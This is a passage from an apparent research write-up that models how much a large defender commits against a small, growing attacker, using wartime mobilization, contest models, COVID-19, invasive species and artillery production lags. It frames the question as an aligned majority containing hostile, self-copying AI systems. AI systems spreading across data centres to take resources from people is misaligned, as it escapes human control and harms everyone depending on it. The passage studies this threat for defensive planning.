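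Even at 61%, the Soviet share in the table is well below Germany's. The Soviet Union made up for this partly by putting more of its spending into weapons. Goldsmith valued its 1942 munitions output at $11.5 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for Germany. The Soviet Union also received aid from its allies, while Germany had to keep some of its forces away from the Soviet front. The Soviet Union needed a large mobilization share to survive, but that would not have been enough if the money had gone mainly to soldiers' pay.

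An aligned majority with 99% of all resources looks more like the United States facing Japan, and at a low cost ratio it would need to commit only a small share. A high cost ratio would bring it closer to the Soviet position. If the attacker had 5% of all resources and the cost ratio were 10, the majority would need to commit 53% of its resources, about the share Britain committed at its peak.

### Ukraine, Israel and Russia in 2025

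The shares of their economies that countries devoted to the world wars may not be repeatable. Broadberry and Harrison suggest that the years from 1914 to 1945 were unique, because nuclear weapons have since given states a much cheaper way to acquire enormous destructive power. In SIPRI's figures for 2025, only Ukraine came close, spending an estimated 40% of its GDP on its military. Israel spent 7.8% and Russia an estimated 7.5%.

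Part of the 40% came from outside Ukraine's economy. Its military spending of $84.1 billion implies a GDP of about $210 billion, so the $52.2 billion of budget support from its partners was equal to about a quarter of GDP. When partners pay for pensions, schools and hospitals, the government can spend its own taxes on the army. Harrison treated British and Soviet imports as reducing the domestic burden of the war by their full value. Subtracting the budget support from Ukraine's military spending in the same way leaves $31.9 billion, or 15% of GDP.

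The finance share is probably between 15% and 40%. The lower figure assumes that every dollar of support relieved the military budget, and Ukraine may have to repay some of the money. Ukraine's use share is probably above 40%, because SIPRI's figure leaves out military aid from other countries. Ukraine therefore shows that a modern state can direct 40% of its GDP to a war while others help pay for its civilian needs, but not that a defender could do so without outside support.

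Israel spent 5.2% of its GDP on its military in 2016, and several years of rearmament and war have since added less than three percentage points. Its military spending fell by 4.9% in real terms in 2025. It also received $3.8 billion in American military aid that year, about 0.6% of its GDP.

Russia's low share is more surprising, because it was in the fourth year of a full-scale invasion. The size of its economy explains a good deal of this. At market exchange rates, it is about twelve times as large as Ukraine's, so Russia could spend more than twice as much as Ukraine while committing less than a fifth as large a share of its economy. Russia could also draw on large stocks of Soviet tanks and shells paid for by earlier budgets.

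Russia has also economized. SIPRI reports that Russia turned to buying large numbers of cheaper weapons as the war became one of attrition. Drones partly made up for the loss of aircraft and armoured vehicles. But sanctions raised Russia's costs, because it had to find new suppliers who charged more.

One probable reason the Russian government did not spend more to win sooner is that Russia was not fighting for its survival, so its leaders had less reason to impose the sacrifices that the Soviet Union imposed in 1942. The state budget was already under pressure, as the military took 20% of government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for Russia. A much larger effort would have required higher taxes, more borrowing or deep cuts elsewhere.

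Secrecy makes the Russian figure uncertain. About 79% of the national defence budget was classified in 2025, up from 73% the year before, and some war costs may fall outside SIPRI's estimate. But even if the true burden were twice SIPRI's estimate, it would be only a quarter of the share the Soviet Union committed in 1943.

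## Judging what a large defender commits against a small threat

States fighting for survival have committed more than half of their income to defence. A large defender facing a much smaller attacker may commit far less, because it often has, or believes it has, little to lose. Economists who study conflict have modelled this choice, and American wars, COVID-19 and invasive species provide rough tests of their model.

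### Hirshleifer's paradox of power

Poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that this happens because the poorer or smaller side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

In his model, which Heley (2022) restates with worked graphs, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and they split the pool according to their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂. Side 1 receives the fraction

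F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

where m measures how decisive fighting is. When m is 1, a side's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting effort. When m is higher, a small lead in effort wins a much larger share.

In the simplest version, m is 1 and the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce. If one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40, each does best by putting 25 units into fighting, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50 units with the rest and receive 25 each, so the poorer side gets half of the income with only 40% of the resources.

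Both sides commit 25 units to fighting because they face the same trade-off. Whichever side moves a unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks by the same amount and that side's share of it grows by the same amount. The 25 units are a larger proportion of the smaller side's resources.

A side with less than a quarter of all resources can't commit that much, so it commits everything it has. This version of the model therefore predicts that a hostile group with 1% of resources would commit all of them, which matches the assumption.

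### The best response to a small attacker

We derive a version for a defender facing such an attacker. The two sides together hold resources T. The attacker commits everything it holds, f, and the defender commits F. The defender's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, F/(F + f). If the defender is defeated, it loses its stake, s, measured as a fraction of T.

*The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, calculates a contestant's expected payoff as its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, minus its effort. With a prize of s·T, the defender's payoff is

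s·T·F/(F + f) − F

Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives s·T·f = (F + f)², so the defender's best effort is

F = √(s·f·T) − f

or zero if this is negative. When everything is at stake, the payoff is the same as the defender's payoff in Hirshleifer's simplest version, once the attacker has committed everything. The table shows the results for T = 100 and f = 1.

| Stake (s) | Best effort (F) | Share of the defender's 99 | Defender's chance of winning |
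|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 9.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 6.1 | 6.1% | 86% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.2% | 68% |
| 4% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A defender with 99% of the resources could always match an attacker with the other 1%. How much more it commits depends on how much is at stake. If the defender thinks the attacker can take only 1% of the total, its best policy is to let the attacker have that 1%.

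The defender's effort grows less than in proportion to the attacker's resources. Against an attacker with 0.1% of resources and everything at stake, the defender's effort is 3.1, a third of its effort against an attacker ten times as large. Against an attacker with 5%, it is 17.4, about 18% of what the defender has.

The results also depend on how decisive fighting is, which m measures. With everything at stake, raising m from 1 to 2 reduces the defender's best effort from 9 units to 5.7 and the attacker's chance of winning from 10% to 3%. At m = 4, the best effort is 3.3 units and the attacker's chance is 0.8%, less than its share of resources. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough.

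### Best effort and break-even

A defender usually has an advantage over an attacker with equal weapons, but not always, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out. They allow for this by giving the two sides' efforts different weights. The cost ratio, k, does the same job here, and the best effort becomes

F = √(s·k·f·T) − k·f

As a share of the defender's 99 units, this gives:

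| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best share, everything at stake | 9.1% | 14.5% | 21.8% |
| Best share, half at stake | 6.1% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Best share, a tenth at stake | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Break-even share | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.1% |

As the cost ratio rises, a defender with a great deal at stake commits more, while one with little at stake gives up. With a tenth at stake and a cost ratio of 3, the defender does best by committing slightly less than the break-even share. Reaching break-even is worthwhile only if the stake is at least 4·k·f/T, where k is the cost ratio. Against an attacker with 1% of resources, this minimum stake is 4% at a cost ratio of 1 and 40% at a cost ratio of 10.

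The best effort also never exceeds a quarter of the stake, whatever the cost ratio. The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending has the same 25% limit when β is 1, because the chance of losing then has the same mathematical form.

The limit can be used to estimate the minimum stake implied by a historical defender's commitment. A defender that commits 1% of its annual income is behaving as if at least 4% of a year's income were at stake. The stake can exceed a year's income, because a defeat may do damage for decades. If losing a one-year contest would cost the equivalent of 30 years of income, s is 30 and the defender in the first table should commit 54% of its resources. Britain's wartime share, which was well above a quarter of annual income, is therefore consistent with the formula.

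### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a single defender that knows the attacker's size and its own stake, cares only about average losses, and can use its resources immediately. It also assumes that the contest happens only once and that the attacker does not grow while the defender decides.

Free-riding alone could reduce defensive effort a good deal. If ten equal owners share the stake and each decides separately, each considers only a tenth of the total loss. With everything at stake and a cost ratio of 1, their combined effort falls from 9 to 2.2, which is what a single defender would commit with a tenth at stake.

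Another weak point is the assumption that success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. It implies that a defender that spends nothing is certain to lose, however little the attacker spends, which is unrealistic for a state or company with ordinary locks and police. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this ratio form with one based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, under which a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning.

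If the defender's chance of winning instead takes the difference form, 1/(1 + e^(f − F)), the best effort is 5.6 with everything at stake, 3.1 with a tenth at stake and zero with a hundredth. Effort still falls with the stake, but less steeply. These figures also depend on an arbitrary scale, since multiplying the difference by another number would change them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from real conflicts, so the numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

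### Why strong states hold back

The formula takes the stake as given. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, offered a reason the stake is usually low for the stronger side. The rebels in Algeria and Vietnam could not invade France or the United States, so neither country's survival was at risk. The rebels faced occupation, which made the war total for them even though it was limited for the great power.

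In a limited war, a government has to weigh the war's need for money and soldiers against every other public purpose. Mack argued that full mobilization is politically impossible in such a war, and that governments don't think they need it because they expect their superior forces to win. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still withdrew. The United States later sent about 500,000 troops to Vietnam, which Mack put at less than a quarter of 1% of the American population.

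He also expected commitment to weaken as a war dragged on, because taxes and casualties rise while the benefit to voters remains unclear. After the Tet offensive of 1968, in which communist forces attacked across South Vietnam, the American government refused its generals another 200,000 men, even though the military situation had worsened. France lost only 3% of its forces in Indochina at the battle of Dien Bien Phu, but the defeat left its government politically unable to continue the war. The formula doesn't account for this decline in commitment, because it treats the stake as fixed.

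Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that a state's relative power is a poor guide to how much it thinks is at stake. Strong states sometimes treat a distant conflict as a matter of survival. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route around the Cape, and that keeping the Cape depended on resisting two small republics inland. Similar reasoning helped bring the United States into Vietnam. A strong state's resolve can also grow once it has started fighting.

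This objection is convincing, but how much a defender commits still depends on its stake. It means an analyst has to find out what the defender believes would follow from a defeat, because comparing the two sides' resources won't show this. Hostile AI systems could operate inside the defender's own data centres, so Mack's main reason for expecting a low stake would not apply to them. People who doubted that such systems could spread might still treat them like a distant insurgency.

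A limited commitment has usually been enough for the stronger side to win. Arreguín-Toft counted wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's power, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and its success rate rose over time.

### American wars since 1950

The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) estimates what each war cost in its most expensive year. We calculated the last column below by multiplying the war's cost by four, which gives the smallest stake that would justify the cost under the formula.

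| War | Peak year | War cost (% of GDP) | All defence (% of GDP) | Smallest matching stake (% of a year's GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 1952 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17 |
| Vietnam | 1968 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Persian Gulf | 1991 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations | 2008 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 5 |

These costs are all a small fraction of what the United States committed to the Second World War, which supports Mack's general point.

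The definitions differ from war to war. The Vietnam figure is the Pentagon's estimate of what the fighting added to the normal cost of its forces. The figure for the wars after 2001 is the money Congress set aside for them, which seems to cover more kinds of expense. If both figures used the same definition, the gap between them would probably be wider. None of the figures includes veterans' benefits, interest on war debt or aid to allies.

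Korea is the hardest case to interpret because the United States was rearming against the Soviet Union at the same time. Total defence spending rose from roughly 5% of GDP in 1950 to 13.2% in 1952. The Congressional Research Service measured the war's cost as spending above a trend line running from the three years before the war to the three years after it, so its estimate excludes most of the rearmament. A small war led to an increase of about eight percentage points because Americans saw a much larger enemy behind it. This supports Arreguín-Toft's objection that perceived stakes can far exceed the immediate ones.

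The largest member of a coalition does not always pay for the rest. The Persian Gulf War cost $61 billion, but contributions from allies and money already in the defence budget covered most of it, leaving American taxpayers with a net cost of $4.7 billion.

### The response to September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are closer to the case of a small, hidden group. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. By 2010, Congress had provided more than $1 trillion for the wars that followed.

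Spending at home was much smaller. Federal funding for homeland security, which includes border control, airport screening and protection of infrastructure, rose from roughly $20 billion in 2001 (about 0.2% of GDP) to roughly $70 billion in 2010 (about 0.5%). Some domestic costs appear in the war figures instead, including $28 billion that the Congressional Research Service counts for extra security at military bases in the United States between 2001 and 2009.

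The increase of 0.3 points and the peak war cost of 1.2% add up to a total response of about 1.5% of GDP. Under the formula, a response that large would require a stake of at least 6% of a year's output. The attacks themselves probably cost the American economy less than 1%, so the government was responding to more than the prospect of the same losses again.

The attackers' resources can't explain the size of the response either. Suppose al-Qaeda had $100 million a year to spend, which is probably an overestimate. The American economy was worth about $15 trillion in 2008. At a cost ratio of 1, the formula gives a best effort of about $39 billion, or 0.26% of GDP, even if a whole year's output were at stake. Actual spending was more than five times as high.

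Several explanations are possible. Americans feared far worse attacks, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons. The cost ratio against a hidden group may have been much higher than 1, because the government had to protect thousands of possible targets. Most of the money went to wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States fought opponents much larger than al-Qaeda and pursued aims beyond preventing terrorism.

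The 0.3-point increase at home is therefore the more relevant figure for estimating narrow, usable effort. The full 1.5% is better evidence of what a frightened population will accept after a visible attack.

### COVID-19

Epidemics also resemble the AI case in that a small outbreak can multiply until it threatens everyone. Before 2020, the United States spent very little on preparing for epidemics. The main federal programmes for public-health emergencies together received roughly $3 billion a year, or about 0.015% of GDP, and part of this was for other dangers, such as anthrax. These programmes included the national stockpile of medical supplies, grants to hospitals and states, and the development of emergency drugs and vaccines. A broader count that included military research and ordinary disease monitoring would be several times higher, but still a small fraction of 1% of GDP.

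In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He uses this as a benchmark for spending on AI risk.

The 4% is an average over a longer period. In the second quarter of 2020, American output was about 10% lower than at the end of 2019, so the share given up in the worst months was more than twice as high. For a contest that lasts weeks, the quarterly figure is a better comparison. Both figures somewhat overstate the cost of deliberate defence, because illness, broken supply chains and falling demand from abroad also reduced output.

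Government spending was larger, but most of it supported households, businesses and state governments. Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress approved roughly $5 trillion in relief, nearly a quarter of a year's GDP. Testing, contact tracing, vaccines and treatments received something like $100 billion to $200 billion, or 0.5% to 1% of a year's GDP.

Income support still helped containment, because people find it easier to stay at home if they can pay their rent. But much of it replaced income that people had already lost through the fall in output, so it mainly changed who bore the cost, and including all of it would count the same loss twice. A mobilization share for COVID-19 should add the output given up to the narrow containment spending, for a total of roughly 4.5% to 5% of GDP.

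The United States went from spending almost nothing on COVID-19 to giving up several percent of its output in about two months. It confirmed its first case in January 2020. Congress passed an emergency law worth about $8 billion in early March, and people began staying at home in large numbers in mid-March. On 27 March, a little over nine weeks after the first case, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion.

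An earlier study by Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have been willing to pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Scaling that figure down to a mortality rate of 0.3% gives about 19%. If either amount is the stake, the formula limits the commitment to a quarter of it, or about 5% to 7% of GDP, which is not far above what Americans gave up.

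The agreement may be a coincidence, because a virus does not choose its effort and Jones sees little reason to think that the 4% was optimal. Still, the comparison suggests that a large, decentralized population can give up roughly as much as would be optimal in a simple model, once the danger is obvious. People also had an unusually strong incentive to do so, because staying at home protected them as well as others. But a data centre owner who shut down chips to contain hostile AI systems might be protecting mainly other people.

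### Invasive species

Invasive species are organisms that people have moved to a new region, where they spread and cause harm. Like hostile AI systems that copy themselves, they start in small numbers and are cheapest to remove early. In *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (2022), Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues compiled what governments and others have spent on them since 1960. All amounts are in 2017 dollars.

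| Cost since 1960 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Damage | 1,130.6 |
| All management | 95.3 |
| of which before invasion (prevention) | 2.8 |
| of which after invasion (eradication and control) | 72.7 |

Most of the remaining management spending went to research, education and administration, or served several purposes at once. Defenders spent about 26 times as much after an invasion as before it, and total management spending was less than a tenth of the cost of the damage. *Economic costs of invasive rodents worldwide* finds that management spending on invasive rodents was 50 times as high after invasion as before.

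In the 2010s, management cost about $4.2 billion a year worldwide, or roughly 0.005% of world GDP. This is a third of the share the United States put into its main public-health emergency programmes before COVID-19. The true figure is higher, because Cuthbert and colleagues counted only well-documented costs that someone had paid. Including less reliable and predicted costs raises the total management cost since 1960 to $307.9 billion.

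Spending less on prevention than on control doesn't prove that prevention received too little, since stopping a species at the border should be cheaper than removing it from a continent. Customs services may also inspect cargo without recording the cost as spending on invasive species. The delay in responding is stronger evidence, as the first recorded spending on management came an average of 11 years after the first recorded damage. Cuthbert and colleagues estimate that these delays added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions, but they fitted growth curves to incomplete data, so the amount is uncertain. Some of the apparent delay may also reflect missing records.

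Spending tended to be higher in countries with more damage, as one would expect if governments judge what is at stake by the losses they can already see. But early losses can be a poor guide to later ones. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* models five mammals in Japan and finds that three of them, including the small Indian mongoose, cause very little damage until their population passes a certain density, after which the cost rises steeply. A government that waited for serious damage would not act until the animals were already numerous.

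Even a careful defender can face growing losses. New Zealand has a strong reputation for controlling invasive species, but an earlier estimate put its losses from them at more than 1% of GDP a year. According to *Building a synthesis of economic costs of biological invasions in New Zealand*, the damage is still growing and is well above what the country spends on management.

The formula shows how much worse a defender does if it judges a growing threat by its present size. Suppose hostile systems hold 0.01% of all resources but could eventually take everything. A defender that looks ahead sets the stake at 100%. At a cost ratio of 1, it does best to commit about 1% of its resources, which gives it a 99% chance of winning. A defender that considers only the attacker's present holdings sets the stake at 0.01% and commits nothing. If it recognises the danger once the attacker holds 1% of all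 resources, it does best to commit about nine times as much as the first defender, and its chance of losing has risen from 1% to 10%.

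## Estimating the delay before resources arrive

When an attacker is growing, the timing of the defender's commitment matters as much as its size. The mobilization lag, the time from the first available warning to usable defensive output, has often lasted years even when money was plentiful. Researchers can date its five parts using different kinds of records.

| Part | Ends when | Evidence for the date |
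|---|---|---|
| Detection | someone who watches for threats notices this one | intelligence reports, computer logs, laboratory results |
| Acceptance | people who control resources treat it as serious | official assessments, changes of policy |
| Decision | they settle on a response | laws, orders, pledges |
| Release of funds | suppliers have contracts and money | budgets, contract awards, payments |
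| Production | defenders have output they can use | deliveries that pass inspection |

Each part begins when the previous one ends. Detection begins with the earliest evidence that a competent observer could have recognized at the time. This date is the hardest to determine, because historians know which of many alarming reports turned out to matter. Production needs two end dates, one for the first usable unit and one for when output reaches the level the defender needs, which can be years later.

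The parts can also overlap, for example when a company expands its factory before it has a contract. Adding up five separately measured durations would then overstate the lag.

| | American rearmament | American artillery shells | NATO's 2% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Germany announces rearmament, March 1935 | Russian troops gather near Ukraine, 2021 | Russia seizes Crimea, early 2014 |
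| Acceptance | fall of France, June 1940 | invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | 2014 for some members, 2022 for many |
| Decision | expansion laws, summer 1940 | expansion plans, 2022 | pledge, September 2014 |
| Funds | burden rises from 2% to 11%, 1940–41 | contract for a large new plant, November 2022 | most members reach 2%, 2022–24 |
| Output | munitions production peaks, 1943 | 36% of the target, March 2026 | no common measure |

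The dates for warning and acceptance are matters of judgement. Detection took almost no time in any of these cases, because Germany announced its rearmament and Russia could not hide an army. These cases therefore give little idea of how long a defender would take to find a hidden opponent. The average delay of 11 years in managing invasive species is a better guide.

### Rearmament before and during the Second World War

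Most of Britain's delay came after its experts had accepted the threat from Germany and before the government was willing to pay for a full response. In February 1934 a committee of civil servants and military chiefs named Germany as the country's ultimate potential enemy. Military spending rose over the following years but was still only 15% of national income in 1939, a year that included four months of war. In 1940 it reached 44%.

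According to Harrison, Britain and the United States mobilized their economies only once they saw war as inevitable, while the Soviet Union began in peacetime as insurance against an attack. He also gives the largest two-year rise in each country's military burden.

| Country | Largest two-year rise (percentage points) | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 44 | 1940–42 |
| Japan | 43 | 1942–44 |
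| Britain | 38 | 1939–41 |
| United States | 31–32 | 1941–43 |
| Germany | 29 | 1939–41 |
| Italy | 15 | 1939–41 |

Britain and the United States increased their shares at a broadly similar pace, but the American increase, from 2% in 1940 to 42% in 1943, came two years later. At Britain's 1940 pace, a defender starting from zero could reach a share of 10% in about four months.

Weapons took longer to arrive. The table below shows American manufacturing output as a percentage of its 1943 level, based on indices that the historian Tassava reproduces.

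| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 4 | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Aircraft | 9 | 22 | 60 | 100 |
| Ships | 9 | 21 | 60 | 100 |

The United States began its military expansion in the summer of 1940, but its munitions output in 1941 was still only a ninth of its 1943 level.

Part of the delay came from companies' reluctance to convert their factories, because executives in many industries feared losing customers to competitors that kept making consumer goods. In 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed that the car makers switch to aircraft, but the companies and many federal officials rejected the idea. Tassava reports that the car makers fully converted only in 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and contributed substantially to aircraft production only in 1943. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and an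 order that binds every company removes the fear of losing customers to competitors. Owners of AI chips would face the same problem if the first cloud company to turn away customers for the sake of containment lost them to rivals.

Merchant shipbuilding started sooner because it already had an agency in charge. Congress had created the Maritime Commission in 1936 to revive the industry, and the commission paid for new and larger shipyards. American yards had built 71 ships between 1930 and 1936. The commission's yards built 106 between 1938 and 1940, and almost as many in 1941 alone.

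Some figures for the American surge use federal budget years, and reading these as calendar years would date the surge six months or more too late. Tassava, like VoxEU, uses budget years, which probably largely explains why Tassava's figures for defence spending, 16% of GDP in 1942 and 32% in 1943, are well below Harrison's 31% and 42%.

The Allies won despite their delay partly because they held off defeat while they mobilized, as Harrison emphasizes. It also helped that their opponents' resources grew slowly. In his figures, the combined GDP of the main Axis economies, including occupied France but not most other conquests, rose by about a third between 1938 and 1941. At that rate it would have taken about seven years to double.

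### Artillery ammunition since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 a month of NATO's standard artillery round, the 155-millimetre shell. The US Army set out to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, but output in March 2026 was 36,000, according to an inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

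The army's forecasts were too optimistic for years. Output doubled to about 28,000 shells a month in 2023, and Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* quoted an expectation of 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of the following year. Output reached 40,000 in the summer of 2024 and then stopped rising. In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* reported that the army would miss its goal by only a few months. Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) reported that in July the army moved the date to mid-2026. The inspector general's figure for March 2026 is below 40,000, so either output had fallen or the two counts used different methods.

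Lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. The army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver 2026). The most conspicuous failure among the new plants of that period was a $469 million facility in Mesquite, Texas, which the army expected to make 30,000 metal shell bodies a month. The army issued the contract in November 2022, and the plant opened in May 2024. By March 2026, the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications.

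An attempt to save time caused the plant's failure. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspector general's finding that the army let the contractor adapt machinery designed for an older shell. The machinery was already available, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new equipment. The contractor began missing milestones within seven months.

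Mesquite accounts for less than half of the shortfall. In March 2026 a plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of the planned 35,000, and a Canadian plant was making 10,000 instead of 15,000. A third plant met its goal of 21,000, bringing the total for the three to about 46,000 a month. This is more than the number of finished shells, which suggests that the factories that fill and assemble them were also limiting output.

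The army expects those factories to be able to handle 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but they will still need enough shell bodies. It plans for the three working plants to make 71,000 bodies a month and Mesquite 20,000, with new suppliers adding another 9,000 by December 2028. The army might therefore not reach 100,000 shells a month until nearly seven years after the invasion.

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. It delivered about half by the deadline and the rest by roughly the end of 2024. Some of these shells came from existing stocks, so the deliveries overstate how quickly factories responded.

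France raised its output from 30,000 shells a year in 2022 to 60,000 in 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). It aims for 150,000 in 2029, but it didn't order the factory expansion until November 2026, nearly five years after the invasion. A few weeks earlier, the only French company able to make the shell bodies had entered insolvency proceedings.

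The German arms company Rheinmetall was much faster, building a new plant in 15 months and opening it in August 2025. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* reports that the company expects to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027. But building quickly shortened only part of the delay, because construction began about two years after the invasion and the plant will need about another two years after opening to reach full capacity.

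### Money released and weapons delivered

A defender's budget can make it look ready years before it is. By the end of 2025, the United States had disbursed only about half of the $127 billion it had allocated to its Department of Defense for Ukraine-related support. Congress had approved the last large package about 20 months earlier, in April 2024.

Much of the undisbursed half may already have been committed to suppliers, because governments often sign a contract soon after receiving funds and pay as the work proceeds. A low disbursement rate can therefore reflect slow production rather than slow administration.

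For the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the first four parts of the lag took about three months from the invasion, and production was expected to take at least four years. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, reports that the Pentagon received funds for replacements on 1 May 2022 and placed an order within 20 days. The Pentagon and the manufacturer later estimated that the missiles would not arrive before mid-2026.

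The United States had not bought a Stinger for itself in 18 years. Some parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine.

| Missile | Purchases before the invasion | Production, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | no American purchases for 18 years | no replacements expected before mid-2026 |
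| Javelin (anti-tank) | production line barely active | +14% |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | over 26,000 bought, 2017–21 | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE (missile interceptor) | over 1,000 bought, 2015–21 | more than +100% |

The Pentagon provided money quickly for all four missiles, so Loidolt concludes that orders and investments made before the crisis explain the differences. A comparison of four missiles chosen for their contrasts can't prove this, but the dates support it. The manufacturer of the PAC-3 MSE finished expanding its factory in late 2022, soon after the invasion, but had begun the work in 2019.

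A contract is also weak evidence of output. Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*, reports that the contractor had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. For complex missiles, CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing times of 25 to 51 months. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reports that the contracts that followed the 2026 war with Iran mostly pay for capacity still under construction.

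### From pledge to compliance in NATO

NATO's targets measure a different delay, because its members promised spending rather than a quantity of weapons. In September 2014, about six months after Russia seized Crimea, they agreed to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Most members reached the target only between 2022 and 2024, so a typical member took eight to ten years. Three members with armed forces were still below 2% in 2025, eleven years after the pledge.

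The pledge gave members ten years, so much of this delay was part of the agreement. Many governments also made the pledge before they felt threatened enough to pay for it. A pledge made in response to a shock can therefore be a poor sign that acceptance is complete.

The 2025 pledge requires NATO members to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. NATO expected five members to exceed 3.5% in 2026, but some, including Poland, were above that level before the pledge. The European members and Canada were together projected to spend 2.53% in 2026, and would need to add about 0.11 percentage points a year to reach 3.5% on time. It is too early to measure how long members take to comply. Spending that meets the target in 2035 may also buy equipment that arrives several years later.

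### The arithmetic of delay

The cost of a lag depends on how fast the attacker grows. Suppose an attacker starts with a fraction r₀ of all resources and doubles its holdings every D months. After a lag of L months it holds r₀ × 2^(L/D), and the break-even share becomes

d = k·a·r₀·2^(L/D) / (1 − r₀·2^(L/D))

where k is the cost ratio and a is the share of its resources that the attacker commits. While the attacker is small, the bottom of the fraction stays close to 1, so the lag multiplies the break-even share by about 2^(L/D).

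An attacker that starts at 0.5% and doubles every six months reaches 4% after eighteen months. At a cost ratio of 1, the defender then needs slightly more than 4% of its own resources to offset it. The table gives the break-even share for the same starting point with different lags and doubling times.

| Lag | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
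| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 1.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| 18 months | 1.4% | 4.2% | 47% |

At a cost ratio of 10 and a doubling time of six months, an eighteen-month lag raises the break-even share from 5% to 42%.

The formula can also give the longest lag that a defender can tolerate. A defender willing to commit a share d can offset an attacker that holds up to d/(k·a + d) of all resources. If the cost ratio is 10 and the attacker starts with 0.5% of all resources and doubles that share every six months, a defender willing to commit 10% can tolerate a lag of about six months. One willing to commit 55%, Britain's wartime peak, can tolerate about twenty. Committing more than five times as much adds only about fourteen months, because each doubling of the commitment adds roughly one doubling time.

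American shell production took 49 months to rise from 14,000 to 36,000 a month. In that time, an opponent that doubled every six months would have grown nearly 300-fold. An aligned majority would already own most of the chips it needed. If it could also already recognise hostile systems, its production stage could be much shorter than the time it takes to build a factory.

A constant doubling time is a strong assumption. Growth would slow as the attacker ran out of chips it could reach, and even a small early effort by the defender could lengthen the doubling time. Delay could also do more harm than the formula suggests if it let the hostile population grow past the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model, above which the same rate of removal no longer shrinks the population.

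### What shortens the lag

Until their stockpiles run out, defenders don't have to wait for production. The United States sent Ukraine more than three million shells, about 18 years of output at the pre-invasion rate. Replacing three million at the March 2026 rate would take nearly seven years, even if the army fired and sold none. Other stocks are much smaller. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, a senior French senator estimated that his country's forces would begin to have real difficulties after fifteen days of fighting.

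Standby plants help only if they can make what the defender now needs. The old machinery for Mesquite was available at once but unsuitable for the newer shell. Regular small orders are a better safeguard, because they keep workers in practice and reveal missing parts before a crisis. According to a 1982 Pentagon exercise that Loidolt cites, even a six-month surge would barely increase production, largely because some components took so long to make.

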